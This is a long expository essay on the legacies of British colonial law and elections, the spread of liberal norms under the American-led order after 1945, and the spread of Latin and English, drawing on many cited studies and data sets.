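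The persistence of the common law is much clearer. Klerman and colleagues list only one former British colony with a civil law system today, Swaziland (now Eswatini), where Dutch-derived law came first and British rule changed it little. Their classification makes the pattern look slightly neater than it was, because it counts Egypt, which has French-style law, as a former Ottoman territory, although Britain occupied it from 1882 and dominated it for decades. But where Britain firmly established the common law, it has survived coups, revolutions and decades of one-party rule. It has survived in poor countries as well as rich ones, so a legal form can evidently last for generations without bringing the prosperity its admirers credit it with.

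### Who could elect an assembly

Paine (2018), in *Colonial Institutions and Democracy*, recorded when 119 Western European colonies first elected a legislature. He counted a colony as a settler colony if Europeans had ever made up at least 5 percent of its population. On his estimates for 1600 to 1945, a British settler colony had a 71 percent chance of having an elected legislature in a given year. The chance was 13 percent in other British colonies and 11 percent in the settler colonies of other powers. Paine's explanation is that settlers copied the institutions they knew, and Britain had a much stronger parliament than France, Spain or Portugal for most of this period.

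The largest settler colonies soon went further and gained responsible government, in which a cabinet governs only while it has the support of the elected legislature. Owen, in *Democratisation and the British Empire*, dates this to 1848 in Canada, the 1850s in most of the Australian colonies, 1856 in New Zealand and 1872 in the Cape Colony. Some of these places became more democratic than Britain. In 1893, women in New Zealand gained the vote in national elections, 25 years before any women in Britain. But Australia and Canada kept many indigenous people off the electoral rolls.

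Owen argues that British ministers granted responsible government mainly because it was cheap. Settlers who chose their own government were more willing to pay for it, so ministers looked for colonies that were loyal and solvent. Elsewhere Britain preferred the Crown colony, in which a governor from London ruled with a council he largely appointed.

White settlers therefore helped to create parliaments but often opposed sharing them with non-white people. Jamaica had elected an assembly since the seventeenth century. After slavery ended, more black smallholders qualified to vote, and in 1866 the planters who controlled the assembly abolished it and accepted direct rule from London. South Africa's parliament removed the last non-white voters in the Cape from the common roll in 1956. Paine estimates that between 1955 and 1970, 70 percent of people in African countries with few settlers had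 the legal right to vote, compared with 26 percent in those with many. The estimate covers all the European empires, and only two of the settler cases, South Africa and Zimbabwe, were British.

In India, where few Europeans settled, Britain introduced elected town councils and district boards in 1882. From 1892 these bodies could nominate a minority of the members of provincial councils. Officials lost their majority on the provincial councils in 1909, but the British government denied that it intended to make Indian ministers answerable to those councils. Owen interprets these reforms as a way to strengthen British rule. Elections showed officials which Indians could persuade others to accept higher taxes, and they brought opposition into the open. Separate electorates, in which Muslims voted only for Muslim candidates, also encouraged politicians to speak for one community rather than the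 whole country.

### Democracy after independence

Lee and Paine (2019), in *British colonialism and democracy*, found that former British colonies were considerably more democratic than other countries immediately after independence, but that the difference had mostly disappeared after the Cold War. They attribute the early lead to Britain's more consistent insistence than other powers on competitive elections before independence. Many of the new democracies were not firmly established, and superpower rivalry made them harder to sustain. After the Cold War, international pressure for democracy weakened dictatorships in countries that Britain had not ruled, which narrowed the gap further.

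Other researchers credit British rule with more lasting effects. Owen describes statistical studies in which countries that spent longer under British rule were more likely to remain democratic. He also quotes the political scientist Myron Weiner, who observed in the 1980s that every country of at least a million people that had left colonial rule since the Second World War and stayed continuously democratic was a former British colony. Weiner's observation covers only the countries that stayed democratic, so it could be true even if most former British colonies did not. Weiner was also writing before the Cold War ended, when much of the convergence had yet to happen.

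The length of British rule may matter mainly because it often went with a longer experience of elections. *Colonial Democratic Legacies*, by Wilkinson and Onorato, stresses that electoral institutions varied enormously within each empire, so the name of the colonial power is a crude measure. *Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship*, by Lee and Paine (2024), examines 107 countries that gained independence from a Western power. All but eight had held at least one national election under colonial rule, but many held their first less than ten years before independence. Countries with several decades of at least minimally competitive elections usually became lasting democracies. Those with a shorter experience more often had a coup or a ruling party that kept itself in power. Lee told the People Power Politics Podcast (2024) that he and Paine used a threshold of about 15 years, and that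 an election held just before independence had "virtually no effect".

Colonies with long experience of elections could still be very undemocratic. Early electorates were tiny, and the councils often had little power. Lee and Paine argue that these elections still mattered because local politicians had time to build parties and get used to competing for votes. After independence, well-organised parties made it harder for soldiers to seize power.

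Bjørnskov and Rode (2021), in *Late colonial antecedents of modern democracy*, reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. They used the *Statesman's Yearbook*, an annual reference work, to record which territories had representative bodies shortly after the Second World War. These bodies predicted democracy in recent decades, while the size of the European population did not. According to Punditokraterne's blog post about the research, *Democratic colonies and modern democracy*, 30 of the 39 countries that were democratic before independence are democracies today, compared with 7 of the other 36.

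None of these studies can fully separate the effects of elections from the effects of the conditions that led to them. Lee and Paine find that colonies without many settlers usually got early elections where an educated middle class had demanded them. Such a class might have helped democracy to survive even if the British had refused to hold early elections. Owen adds that anti-colonial movements taught people to organise and protest, skills that British-designed assemblies did little to develop.

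### India and Uganda

India had 65 years of limited elections before independence in 1947. The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, fought many of them, and its ministers ran most provinces from 1937 to 1939. India's leaders introduced universal adult suffrage, which the British had never allowed there, and about 173 million people could vote in the first general election of 1951–52. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975 and jailed opponents, but she held an election in 1977, lost it and left office. In 2021 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, reclassified India as an electoral autocracy, largely because of pressure on the media and civil society, although governments there still lose elections.

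Pakistan is a difficult case for explanations based only on British rule or early elections. Most of its territory had had the same colonial election laws as India, which gave only a minority of adults the vote. Yet the army took power in 1958, before the country had held a direct national election. To explain the difference from India, historians often point to political parties. Congress had deep local organisations across most of India, while the Muslim League had become strong in much of the future Pakistan only in the last years of British rule.

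Ugandans first elected members of their colonial legislature directly in 1958, four years before independence, and the kingdom of Buganda refused to take part. Ghana and Kenya also got mass elections late. *Voting, Nationhood and Citizenship in Late Colonial Africa* finds that the secret ballot and adult suffrage became central to the end of British rule in all three countries, despite the doubts of some British commentators. Voters hoped these elections would bring equality and a share in prosperity, but the elections also encouraged local politicians to trade favours for votes.

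Uganda's prime minister, Milton Obote, suspended the constitution in 1966 and sent troops against Buganda's king. Idi Amin overthrew him in 1971 and dissolved parliament, and Ugandans did not vote in another national election until 1980. The common law remained in force throughout, and Ugandan judges still apply it. In 1972 the chief justice, Benedicto Kiwanuka, who had been Uganda's first prime minister, ordered the release of a British man whom soldiers were holding illegally. Amin's men then dragged Kiwanuka from the High Court and killed him.

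## How far did the American-led order after 1945 spread liberal norms?

Britain could impose its law on a colony by order. After 1945 the United States ruled few foreign territories, with exceptions such as occupied Germany and Japan, so most governments could choose, at least formally, whether to sign a treaty, join an organisation or copy an American institution. Liberal norms, which limit what rulers can do and protect individual rights, spread to nearly every country on paper but less far in practice. Beliefs about personal freedom have diverged since the 1980s, and since 2025 the United States itself has begun to leave many international bodies.

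### The institutions

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and designed two lenders. The International Monetary Fund would help countries that ran short of foreign currency, and the World Bank would pay for reconstruction and development. Votes in the Fund depend on each member's financial stake. The United States holds about 16.5 percent of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 85 percent.

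The United Nations began in 1945 with 51 members and now has 193. Its Security Council can authorise the use of force, but the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China each received a veto. In 1947, 23 countries signed a trade agreement under which each had to offer all the others the best terms it gave to any one of them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over those rules in 1995. The United States also built alliances. The largest was NATO, which it founded in 1949 with Canada and ten European countries.

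The UN General Assembly approved the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none. Eight countries abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the drafting commission, but diplomats from China, Lebanon, France and Chile also shaped the text, so it was not a purely American product. The Declaration was not binding, but governments later wrote binding treaties, including a covenant on civil and political rights (1966) and conventions on discrimination against women (1979), torture (1984) and children's rights (1989).

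### Why weaker states might consent

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, has the best-known explanation of why other states accepted American leadership. His *After Victory* (2001) compares the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 with the one at the end of the Cold War. A state that wins a major war has more power than it can expect to keep. It can dominate other states, which is expensive and makes enemies, or it can withdraw and lose its chance to shape the peace.

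Ikenberry thinks the most successful winners did neither. They offered weaker states a bargain in which the leader limited its use of power and gave the others a say in joint decisions. In return, the others accepted its leadership and joined institutions that suited it. Because such institutions are hard to replace, they can keep serving the leader after its advantage has shrunk. The bargain works only if weaker states expect the leader to keep its word. Ikenberry argues that a democracy's promises are more believable because foreign governments can follow its debates and lobby its politicians. According to The Nation's *Soft Sells*, a critical essay on Ikenberry and his colleagues, he also uses the weaker states' consent to defend the United States against the charge of empire.

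Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of restraint but doubted that bodies such as NATO and the WTO bind their strongest member. An organisation that depends on one country's soldiers and money has few ways to punish that country. President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 without consulting his allies, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. Washington has also blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, revisited his theory in light of the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the liberal order.

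Another objection is that America allied with and supported dictatorships. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO, and Greece stayed in the alliance under a military junta from 1967 to 1974. The CIA helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's elected president in 1954. American governments also supported Mobutu in Zaire, Suharto in Indonesia and a series of generals in South Korea.

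In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry accepts that American power was often imperial in Latin America and the Middle East. His claim about rules and consent applies mainly to Western Europe and, less fully, to Japan. This reply is historically fair, but it weakens the theory considerably. The countries with the most consensual relations with Washington were mostly industrialised, and most had had working parliaments before 1945. Some would probably have become stable liberal democracies without American leadership. A test of how far the order spread liberal norms therefore has to include Latin American countries such as Guatemala as well as Western European ones such as Belgium.

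### Treaties and constitutions

On paper, liberal norms have spread to almost every state. About 175 states have ratified each of the covenant on civil and political rights and the convention against torture. The women's convention has 189 parties and the children's convention has 196. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 and the torture convention in 1994, but it has not ratified the women's convention and is the only UN member that has not ratified the children's convention. North Korea is a party to the covenant. Saudi Arabia ratified the women's convention in 2000, with a reservation for anything that conflicted with Islamic law, and did not let women drive until 2018.

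Constitutions have a longer American history. In 1987 *Time* magazine estimated that 160 of the world's 170 countries had modelled theirs on that of the United States. Law and Versteeg (2012), in *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution*, tested this kind of claim with 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2006. They recorded whether each one contained any of sixty provisions, nearly all of them rights. Many of these became far more common:

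| Provision | Constitutions with it, 1946 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | 87% | 97% |
| Women's rights | 35% | 91% |
| Judicial review (courts can overrule laws) | 25% | 82% |
| Presumption of innocence | 8% | 74% |
| Right to form political parties | 9% | 65% |
| Right to bear arms | 8% | 2% |

To compare two constitutions, Law and Versteeg calculated a correlation called phi. Let *a* be the number of provisions that both contain, *b* and *c* the numbers that only the first or only the second contains, and *d* the number that neither contains. Then

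φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a*+*b*)(*c*+*d*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*)]

A score of 1 means identical content, 0 means no relationship and −1 means exact opposites. Law and Versteeg put together a "generic" bill of rights from the 25 most common provisions. The US Constitution shares 14 of these, lacks 11 and has 6 others, and neither document contains the remaining 29 of the 60 provisions compared. The score is (14 × 29 − 11 × 6) / √(25 × 35 × 20 × 40), or about 0.41. Counting matches would make the two documents look much more alike, at 43 out of 60, but 29 of those matches are rare provisions that both leave out.

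The average similarity of other constitutions to the American one was 0.30 in 1946, peaked at 0.31 in 1981 and fell to 0.26 by 2006. The American text did not change in the respects measured, so the whole change came from other countries. From the 1980s, Latin American constitutions became much less similar to the American one. So did those of America's military allies, which Law and Versteeg defined as countries that sent troops to Afghanistan in 2001 or Iraq in 2003.

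The fall is small, and part of it may reflect a change in which countries existed, since the data cover 63 constitutions in 1946 and 188 in 2006. The index also counts some American ideas as differences from the United States, because the US Constitution does not mention them. One is judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws, which the Supreme Court claimed in 1803 and which is perhaps the most successful American contribution to constitutional government. A country that writes judicial review into its constitution therefore gets a lower score for similarity to the United States. The same is true of the presumption of innocence, which American courts have long applied.

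Other findings suggest that the American constitutional model did lose influence. After the Second World War, over 80 percent of the constitutions with judicial review followed the American form, in which any ordinary court can rule on whether a law is constitutional. By the mid-1990s, more than half had a separate constitutional court, which Hans Kelsen designed for Austria in the 1920s. Only about 12 percent of countries have a federal system, down from 22 percent in the early twentieth century. About half of all democracies are parliamentary rather than presidential.

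In a published reply, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2012) offered a very different history, in which constitutions have steadily gained new features. If so, an old document that is very hard to amend will look less and less typical, even if later drafters keep most of what it contains. Both accounts fit the table above. Drafters kept free expression and religious freedom and added rights to work, education and union membership that the American founders had not considered. The norms kept spreading after the United States had stopped being the usual model.

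### Did governments keep their promises?

Hathaway (2002) carried out the first large statistical test of human rights treaties, in the *Yale Law Journal*. She gathered data on 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. She compared the records of countries that had ratified a treaty with those of countries that had not, then used regressions to allow for differences such as wealth, war and democracy. She found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better, and for several treaties, members behaved worse than otherwise similar countries.

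Hathaway argues that ratifying a treaty both creates a legal duty and lets a government announce what it stands for. Other countries reward the announcement straight away, but hardly anyone checks how the government behaves. A government under pressure over torture can then ratify a treaty instead of stopping the torture, and the pressure may ease.

It is hard to learn a treaty's effect from such comparisons because governments choose whether to join. If a regime ratifies because it has just been criticised for abuses, ratification will be associated with abuse even if the treaty reduces it somewhat. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons tried to avoid this problem by using influences on ratification that have little direct connection with how police treat prisoners, such as the difficulty of a country's ratification procedure and how many of its neighbours have joined. Differences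 in the treatment of prisoners that follow from those influences are more likely to be effects of the treaty. The method fails if the influences also affect prisoners' treatment in some other way, as neighbours' behaviour may well do.

Simmons found that ratifying human rights treaties improved practice on average, but that the improvement depended on the country. She argues that citizens enforce the treaties. A treaty can put a subject on parliament's agenda, give lawyers something to cite and help campaigners recruit. People in stable democracies mostly have these rights already, and people in stable dictatorships cannot safely organise. The effects should therefore be largest in countries between the two, where people have both a reason to campaign and some chance of winning. Simmons found roughly this pattern for torture and fair trials.

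Some governments ratify human rights treaties because they expect little pressure to comply, and a few have been wrong. Chile ratified the convention against torture in 1988, under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. In 1999 Britain's highest court ruled that the convention had removed Pinochet's immunity for torture committed after it took effect between the countries involved. Britain later sent him home because of his health.

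In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) agree with Simmons that human rights law works best in democracies and in countries with strong civil society groups, but they conclude that treaties may be failing in the most repressive states, where people need them most. Hathaway's results are bleaker, since she found that some treaties go with worse behaviour, but part of the difference may come from the data. Most measures of torture depend on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argues that these monitors have found more information and applied stricter standards over time, so a government that behaves as it did in 1980 would now get a worse score. Treaty membership grew over the same years, so this would make treaties look harmful. After Fariss corrected for it, parties to the torture convention had better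 records than other countries. His correction casts doubt on Hathaway's finding, but it does not show that a treaty can restrain a secure dictator, and none of these researchers claims that one can.

### The rise and fall of democracy

Elections are easier to observe than torture, and two organisations rate political systems every year. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden combines the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses its data to sort countries into democracies and autocracies. Staff at Freedom House, an American organisation, score each country from 0 to 4 on each of 25 questions derived from the Universal Declaration. Most of the Freedom House figures below come from *Freedom in the World 2026*, and the population shares come from its press release, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*.

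| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies (V-Dem) | 36 in 1975; 95 in 2016 | 87 |
| Liberal democracies (V-Dem) | 45 in 2009 | 31 |
| World population in democracies (V-Dem) | 50% in 2005 | 26% |
| Free countries (Freedom House) | 87 in 2005 | 88 |
| World population in Free countries (Freedom House) | 46% two decades ago | 21% |

The number of democracies has fallen only a little, but the share of people who live in one has roughly halved. Our World in Data puts the number of people with democratic rights at 3.9 billion in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025. Much of that drop is due to India, which has 1.4 billion people and which V-Dem no longer counts as a democracy. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight countries by population, since democracy is about people, and on that measure the world's level of democracy is back to where it was in 1978. This measure is more useful for judging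 how many lives an order has changed. Counting every country equally, which is more useful for judging how many states an order has changed, puts the level back to where it was in 1995.

The ratings depend on expert opinion, and some scholars suspect that the experts have become more pessimistic. Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy. Nord and colleagues acknowledge that 21 countries are too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence, so the number of democracies in 2025 could be from 74 to 95.

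Of the 87 countries Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free. Among those rated Partly Free, the middle category, nine rose and are Free today, while 19 fell to Not Free, although many observers in the early 2000s expected these countries to become more democratic. Britain's former colonies had a similar history, in which parliaments mostly survived where people already had long experience of elections.

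The rise from 36 democracies to 95 is also weak evidence of American influence by itself. It began in Portugal in 1974, when junior officers overthrew a government that Washington had treated as an ally, and it sped up when the Soviet Union collapsed. American pressure helped in some places, such as the Philippines in 1986, but local movements and the Soviet collapse caused much of the increase.

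The United States has now declined on both ratings. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over fifty years. They still class it as an electoral democracy and find its elections largely unaffected so far. Their measure of how well Congress checks the president fell by a third in 2025. Freedom House has lowered the American score from 93 out of 100 to 81 since 2005. Among countries it rates Free, only Nauru and Bulgaria lost more.

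### What people believe

The World Values Survey has interviewed people about morality, family, religion and politics since 1981. In its first seven rounds, 76 countries took part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents between them, and 40 questions about values appeared in every round. If American leadership had brought beliefs closer together, the average answers in different countries should have converged.

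Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation between country averages, the usual measure of spread, rose by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and last surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

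Few countries moved in clearly opposite directions. On the questions where answers diverged most, average answers in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became steadily more tolerant of personal choice, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Some places became more tolerant but still fell further behind. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, so the gap between them grew by half. Average income roughly doubled in both places over that period, which counts against the old prediction that people everywhere would adopt Western values as they got richer. Meanwhile, countries in the same region have grown more alike.

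The overall effect is small, and most of the widening happened before the late 2000s. The first survey round covered few countries, but the pattern does not depend on it. In 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in both later decades than in the 1990s.

These results are less damaging to the post-war order than they first appear, because the questions that diverged most concern sex, family and the end of life, which the Universal Declaration hardly touches. In 1948 most American states still treated gay sex as a crime. Western societies changed their views on these subjects later, and much of the world did not follow. In the same survey, large majorities in nearly every country say democracy is a good way to govern, although people differ about what it includes, and some count obedience to rulers as part of it.

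### The leader's withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Both exits took effect a year later. An executive order of February 2025 ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project records, required a review of every international organisation and treaty to which the country belonged. UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights* (2026) gives the administration's reasons, including the complaint, shared by critics of many political views, that governments with bad records used seats on the Council to shield themselves. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, at the end of December 2026.

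The review led to a much longer list. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register, Trump directed the government to withdraw from organisations, conventions and treaties that he judged contrary to American interests. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives the total as 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN. The memorandum defines withdrawal from a UN body as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. The list includes the UN's main climate convention (McBrien, *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties*, 2026), the UN Democracy Fund and International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that helps countries run elections.

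The practical effect is hard to measure because the administration had already stopped working with some of these bodies, as Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) pointed out that week. The list also leaves out the Security Council, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the WTO and NATO. The United States can block major decisions by itself in the first two.

The withdrawals count partly against Ikenberry's theory. A president could begin to leave dozens of institutions with one signature, so they bound the United States only while its leaders wanted them to, much as Schweller suspected. But Ikenberry also expected institutions to outlast the power that built them, and so far most have carried on. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the United States, although they also cut the organisation's planned budget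 by about a fifth. The European Union, China and other WTO members have run a substitute for that organisation's appeals body since 2020. Governments met for the COP31 climate talks in November 2026. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected people to judge the meeting mainly by who took the United States' place.

In September 2026 the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000. Only Russia and Belarus had left before, and the group remains open to working with the United States again, according to Lee (2026) in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift away from*.

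The International Criminal Court, which the United States never joined, is under heavier strain because the US government is working against it. The Associated Press's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reports that several countries have announced their departure as American pressure has grown, while others have joined and investigations continue.

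American funding has been harder to replace than membership. Freedom House records that the United States cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes in 2025, including support for election monitors and independent media. European governments, the most likely substitutes, have sharply cut their spending to support democracy abroad.

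## Why did Latin and English spread, and where did they stop?

A language spreads more slowly than a constitution because people have to learn it. Rome never set out to replace the languages of its provinces, but by the end of its rule Latin had replaced them or was spoken alongside them across most of western Europe. It did not displace Greek in the east. English became the everyday language of whole countries mainly where British settlers took over the land. In India and most other former colonies, it is still a second language spoken by a minority, though far more people have learned it since independence than under British rule.

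### Rome's lack of a language policy

Historians call the spread of Latin "Latinization" to distinguish it from the broader, disputed idea of Romanization. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, the emperors' favourite epic, the god Jupiter promises to make everyone in Italy speak one language, and scholars long looked for a Roman law with a similar aim. Mullen (2023), in *Social Dimensions of Latinization*, reports a consensus that Rome had no such general policy, at least before the emperor Diocletian (284–305), though scholars still disagree about whether he had one. Mullen led LatinNow, a research project that mapped the evidence for Latin and local languages across the western provinces.

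The empire could probably have tried to impose Latin, since it managed to tax its subjects and persecute religious minorities. But Mullen points out in *Language shift, attitudes and management in the Roman West* that educated Romans cared a great deal about Latin and Greek and very little about other languages. Many country people may not have divided their own speech into separate languages. A small stone weight for spinning wool, from Autun in Gaul, has the words *nata vimpi curmi da*, "pretty girl, give me beer". All four words could be either Gaulish (the region's Celtic language) or the local kind of Latin.

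Roman governments did require Latin in some narrower cases. Claudius took citizenship away from a leading Greek who knew no Latin. Citizens other than veterans had to write their wills in Latin, so Caracalla's grant of citizenship in 212 brought huge numbers of Greek speakers under a rule they could not easily follow. Within about twenty years, the emperor Severus Alexander allowed them to write their wills in Greek.

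### Reasons to learn Latin

Latin took hold sooner in Baetica (roughly modern Andalusia) than in Lusitania (much of Portugal and some of western Spain), according to Estarán Tolosa and Herrera Rando in *The Rise of Latin in Hispania Ulterior, Third Century bce–Second Century ce*. They attribute this largely to Baetica's towns. Pliny the Elder counted 175 cities there but only 45 in Lusitania. The geographer Strabo wrote that the Turdetani, a people in Baetica, no longer even remembered their own language. But he was writing from hundreds of miles away, as McDonald (2025) notes in *‘They Are Not Far from Being All Romans’*, a review of LatinNow's three books. Baetica also had rich mines, busy ports and early Italian settlers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of towns from that of trade or immigration.

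LatinNow's contributors most often explain the spread of Latin by trade. Wilson (2023) argues in *Latin, literacy, and the Roman economy* that a shared language made business cheaper, because traders who learned Latin did not need interpreters. McDonald describes a receipt from second-century Egypt in which Aeschines Flavianus, a slave trader from Miletus, sold a woman to a soldier of the fleet at Ravenna. Aeschines wrote the receipt in ungrammatical Latin, using Greek letters.

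The woman he sold had much less choice about what she learned, because slaves who had not grown up with Latin had to pick it up to survive. Wilson thinks earlier scholars overlooked how many people learned it this way. Roads also helped spread Latin by moving traders, soldiers and captives between regions. Rome tolerated local habits even on the roads, and many milestones in the north-west give distances in the Gaulish *leuga* instead of the Roman mile.

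Latin was also the language of Roman law and of Roman citizens, which gave ambitious families a reason to learn it. In 87 BC a Roman governor ruled on a dispute between Spanish communities over land for an aqueduct. His decision was in Latin and used many Roman legal terms, although all the parties were local. Lowe (2016), in *Οὐδὲ τῆς διαλέκτου τῆς σφετέρας ἔτι μεμνημένοι*, argues that dealings like this led community leaders to spread Latin. The historian Elizabeth Meyer, a LatinNow contributor, doubts that law gave people of lower status much reason to learn Latin, because non-citizens could get what little protection they had without knowing the language. Babatha's papers, which use Roman contract clauses in Greek, support her view.

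Meyer suggests that ordinary people wanted Latin for magic, such as writing curses that asked a god to punish a thief. But people also wrote on lead in Gaulish, and if those texts are curses, as some scholars think, Latin was not essential for writing curses.

### Soldiers and Christians

Michael Speidel, another LatinNow contributor, thinks there were too few soldiers for the army to account for the spread of Latin. Scholars such as Celso Cittadini (1533–1627), whose work *The ghost of Vulgar Latin* discusses, were pointing to the army as a carrier four centuries ago. By Speidel's count, only a few thousand veterans left the army each year, in an empire of 70 to 100 million people. If 4,000 retired each year and lived another twenty years, there would have been 80,000 veterans alive at any time, or about one person in a thousand. In Thrace, in the eastern Balkans, only 5 percent of soldiers'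 dedications are in Latin.

The strongest reply to Speidel comes from places where soldiers were much more concentrated. The Batavians of the Rhine delta sent so many men to the army that each family may have supplied one or two. Archaeologists have found many more seal boxes, which protected wax seals, on Batavian farms than on those of their neighbours. They took this as a sign that soldiers and their families wrote to each other, although later work suggests that many of the boxes sealed bags of money. But the large garrison along Hadrian's Wall seems to have had very little effect on writing in the surrounding countryside. Mullen adds that a small group with power and prestige can change how others speak, so Speidel's numbers cannot settle the question. The army probably mattered a lot in some recruiting grounds and much less across the West as a whole.

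Christianity came too late to explain most of the shift to Latin. Robert Wiśniewski, a historian of the early Church, finds no sign of a Latin-speaking Christian in the city of Rome before the last quarter of the second century. Christians there used Greek. Latin was already well established in most of the western provinces when Christianity reached them. Christianity could have made more difference in remote rural areas, where little evidence survives. Outside the empire, as in Ireland, Christianity arrived before Latin.

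### The boundary with Greek

Latin never became the everyday language east of a line through the Balkans, or in Egypt and neighbouring Cyrenaica. People there already used Greek for trade, government and learning. Most leading Romans also spoke Greek and admired its literature, so a merchant in Syria who knew Greek gained little from learning Latin. Latin remained the language of the army's formal business, of some official documents and of a few places such as Berytus (modern Beirut). Official inscriptions in Latin do not always show that local people spoke it. *Greek and Latin in the Moesian provinces* describes Latin boundary stones from the first century AD in an area near the Black Sea where people spoke mostly Greek and Thracian.

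Francisco Beltrán Lloris, who studies ancient Spain, attributes the boundary to the strong common languages of the East, Greek and Aramaic; the West had nothing similar. This fits the broad pattern, but not every case. Etruscan and Iberian had prestige and a long written tradition, but both disappeared quickly. Gaulish had less of either, yet some country people probably still spoke it in the fifth century. Basque and British Celtic, the ancestor of Welsh, outlasted Roman rule.

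### What inscriptions can show

Nearly everything historians know about the spread of Latin comes from written evidence, although most people in the Roman world could not write. LatinNow's database has 190,000 records of inscriptions and writing equipment. It lists far more Roman pens from Britain than from Spain or Gaul, almost certainly because British finds are better recorded. The review *Latinization, local languages, and literacies in the Roman West* (2026) advises caution with the statistics in LatinNow's book of the same title.

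A Latin gravestone does not prove that the dead person spoke Latin. In the Cheffia hills of North Africa, all the known gravestones for women are in Latin, while some for men use a local script. The women may have spoken more Latin than the men, or perhaps only the most Latinized families put up gravestones for women.

Spelling mistakes help get around some of these problems, because people often misspell words by writing them as they pronounce them. In fourth-century Pannonia, roughly western Hungary, someone carved *militabit* for *militavit*, "he served as a soldier", probably because *b* and *v* had come to sound alike. Adamik (2021), in *Romanization and Latinization of the Roman Empire*, used a database of more than 100,000 deviations from standard Latin. Counting only inscriptions with at least one deviation, he compared the average number per inscription in the first to third centuries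 with that in the fourth to seventh. The table shows the increase alongside the later history of Romance languages, which descend from Latin.

| Province | Rise in deviations per inscription | Romance language afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lusitania | 3.2 | Survives |
| Gallia Narbonensis (southern France) | 2.4 | Survives |
| Venetia et Histria (north-east Italy) | 1.5 | Survives |
| Moesia (lower Danube) | 1.3 | None |
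| Dalmatia (eastern Adriatic) | 1.1 | Died out |
| Pannonia | 0.9 | None |
| Britannia | 0.7 | None |

The match is impressive, but it covers only seven provinces. Some of the other measures Adamik tried fitted less well, and none of the figures for the early period alone predicted where a Romance language would survive. More mistakes could mean worse schooling as well as more native speakers. Migration also had a large effect later, when Slavic speakers settled much of the Balkans and Germanic speakers settled eastern Britain. Latin probably lasted where people spoke it at home before Roman rule ended and where no later settlers displaced it.

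### Macaulay's interpreters

Before the British began teaching Indians English, they opened a college in Calcutta in the early 1800s to teach Indian languages, and it produced some of the first textbooks in modern Hindi (Montaut, 2010, *English in India*). Some Indians wanted English, though, and in 1817 wealthy Bengalis helped found the Hindu College in Calcutta, which taught European science and literature.

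Officials disagreed about whether public money for education should go to Sanskrit and Arabic learning or to English. Thomas Babington Macaulay, a historian and politician on the Governor-General's council, argued for English in a Minute (a memorandum) of February 1835. He could read neither Sanskrit nor Arabic, but declared that "a single shelf of a good European library" was worth all the literature of India and Arabia. He wanted to form a class of Indians who would be English in taste, opinions and morals and would act as "interpreters between us and the millions whom we govern". *The Contested Legacy of Macaulay* (Krishna, 2025) quotes this passage, which Indian politicians still attack.

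Macaulay planned to teach English to only a small class of Indians, who would use Indian languages to pass on what they learned. He thought the government could not afford to educate the whole population. The policy worked in the narrow sense that it produced this class. In the 1931 census, only about one Indian in a hundred could read and write English, but that minority supplied many of the Empire's clerks and lawyers and most of the leaders of the independence movement.

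### Settlers and learners

English spread differently in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where settlers brought it with them and soon outnumbered the indigenous people, many of whom died of new diseases or in wars over land. Schools then punished indigenous children for speaking their own languages. Australia had more than 250 languages when the British arrived in 1788, and children now learn only about a dozen of them as a first language. In the Caribbean, enslaved Africans from many societies developed creole languages based largely on English. As under Rome, people cut off from their own communities had little choice about what to speak.

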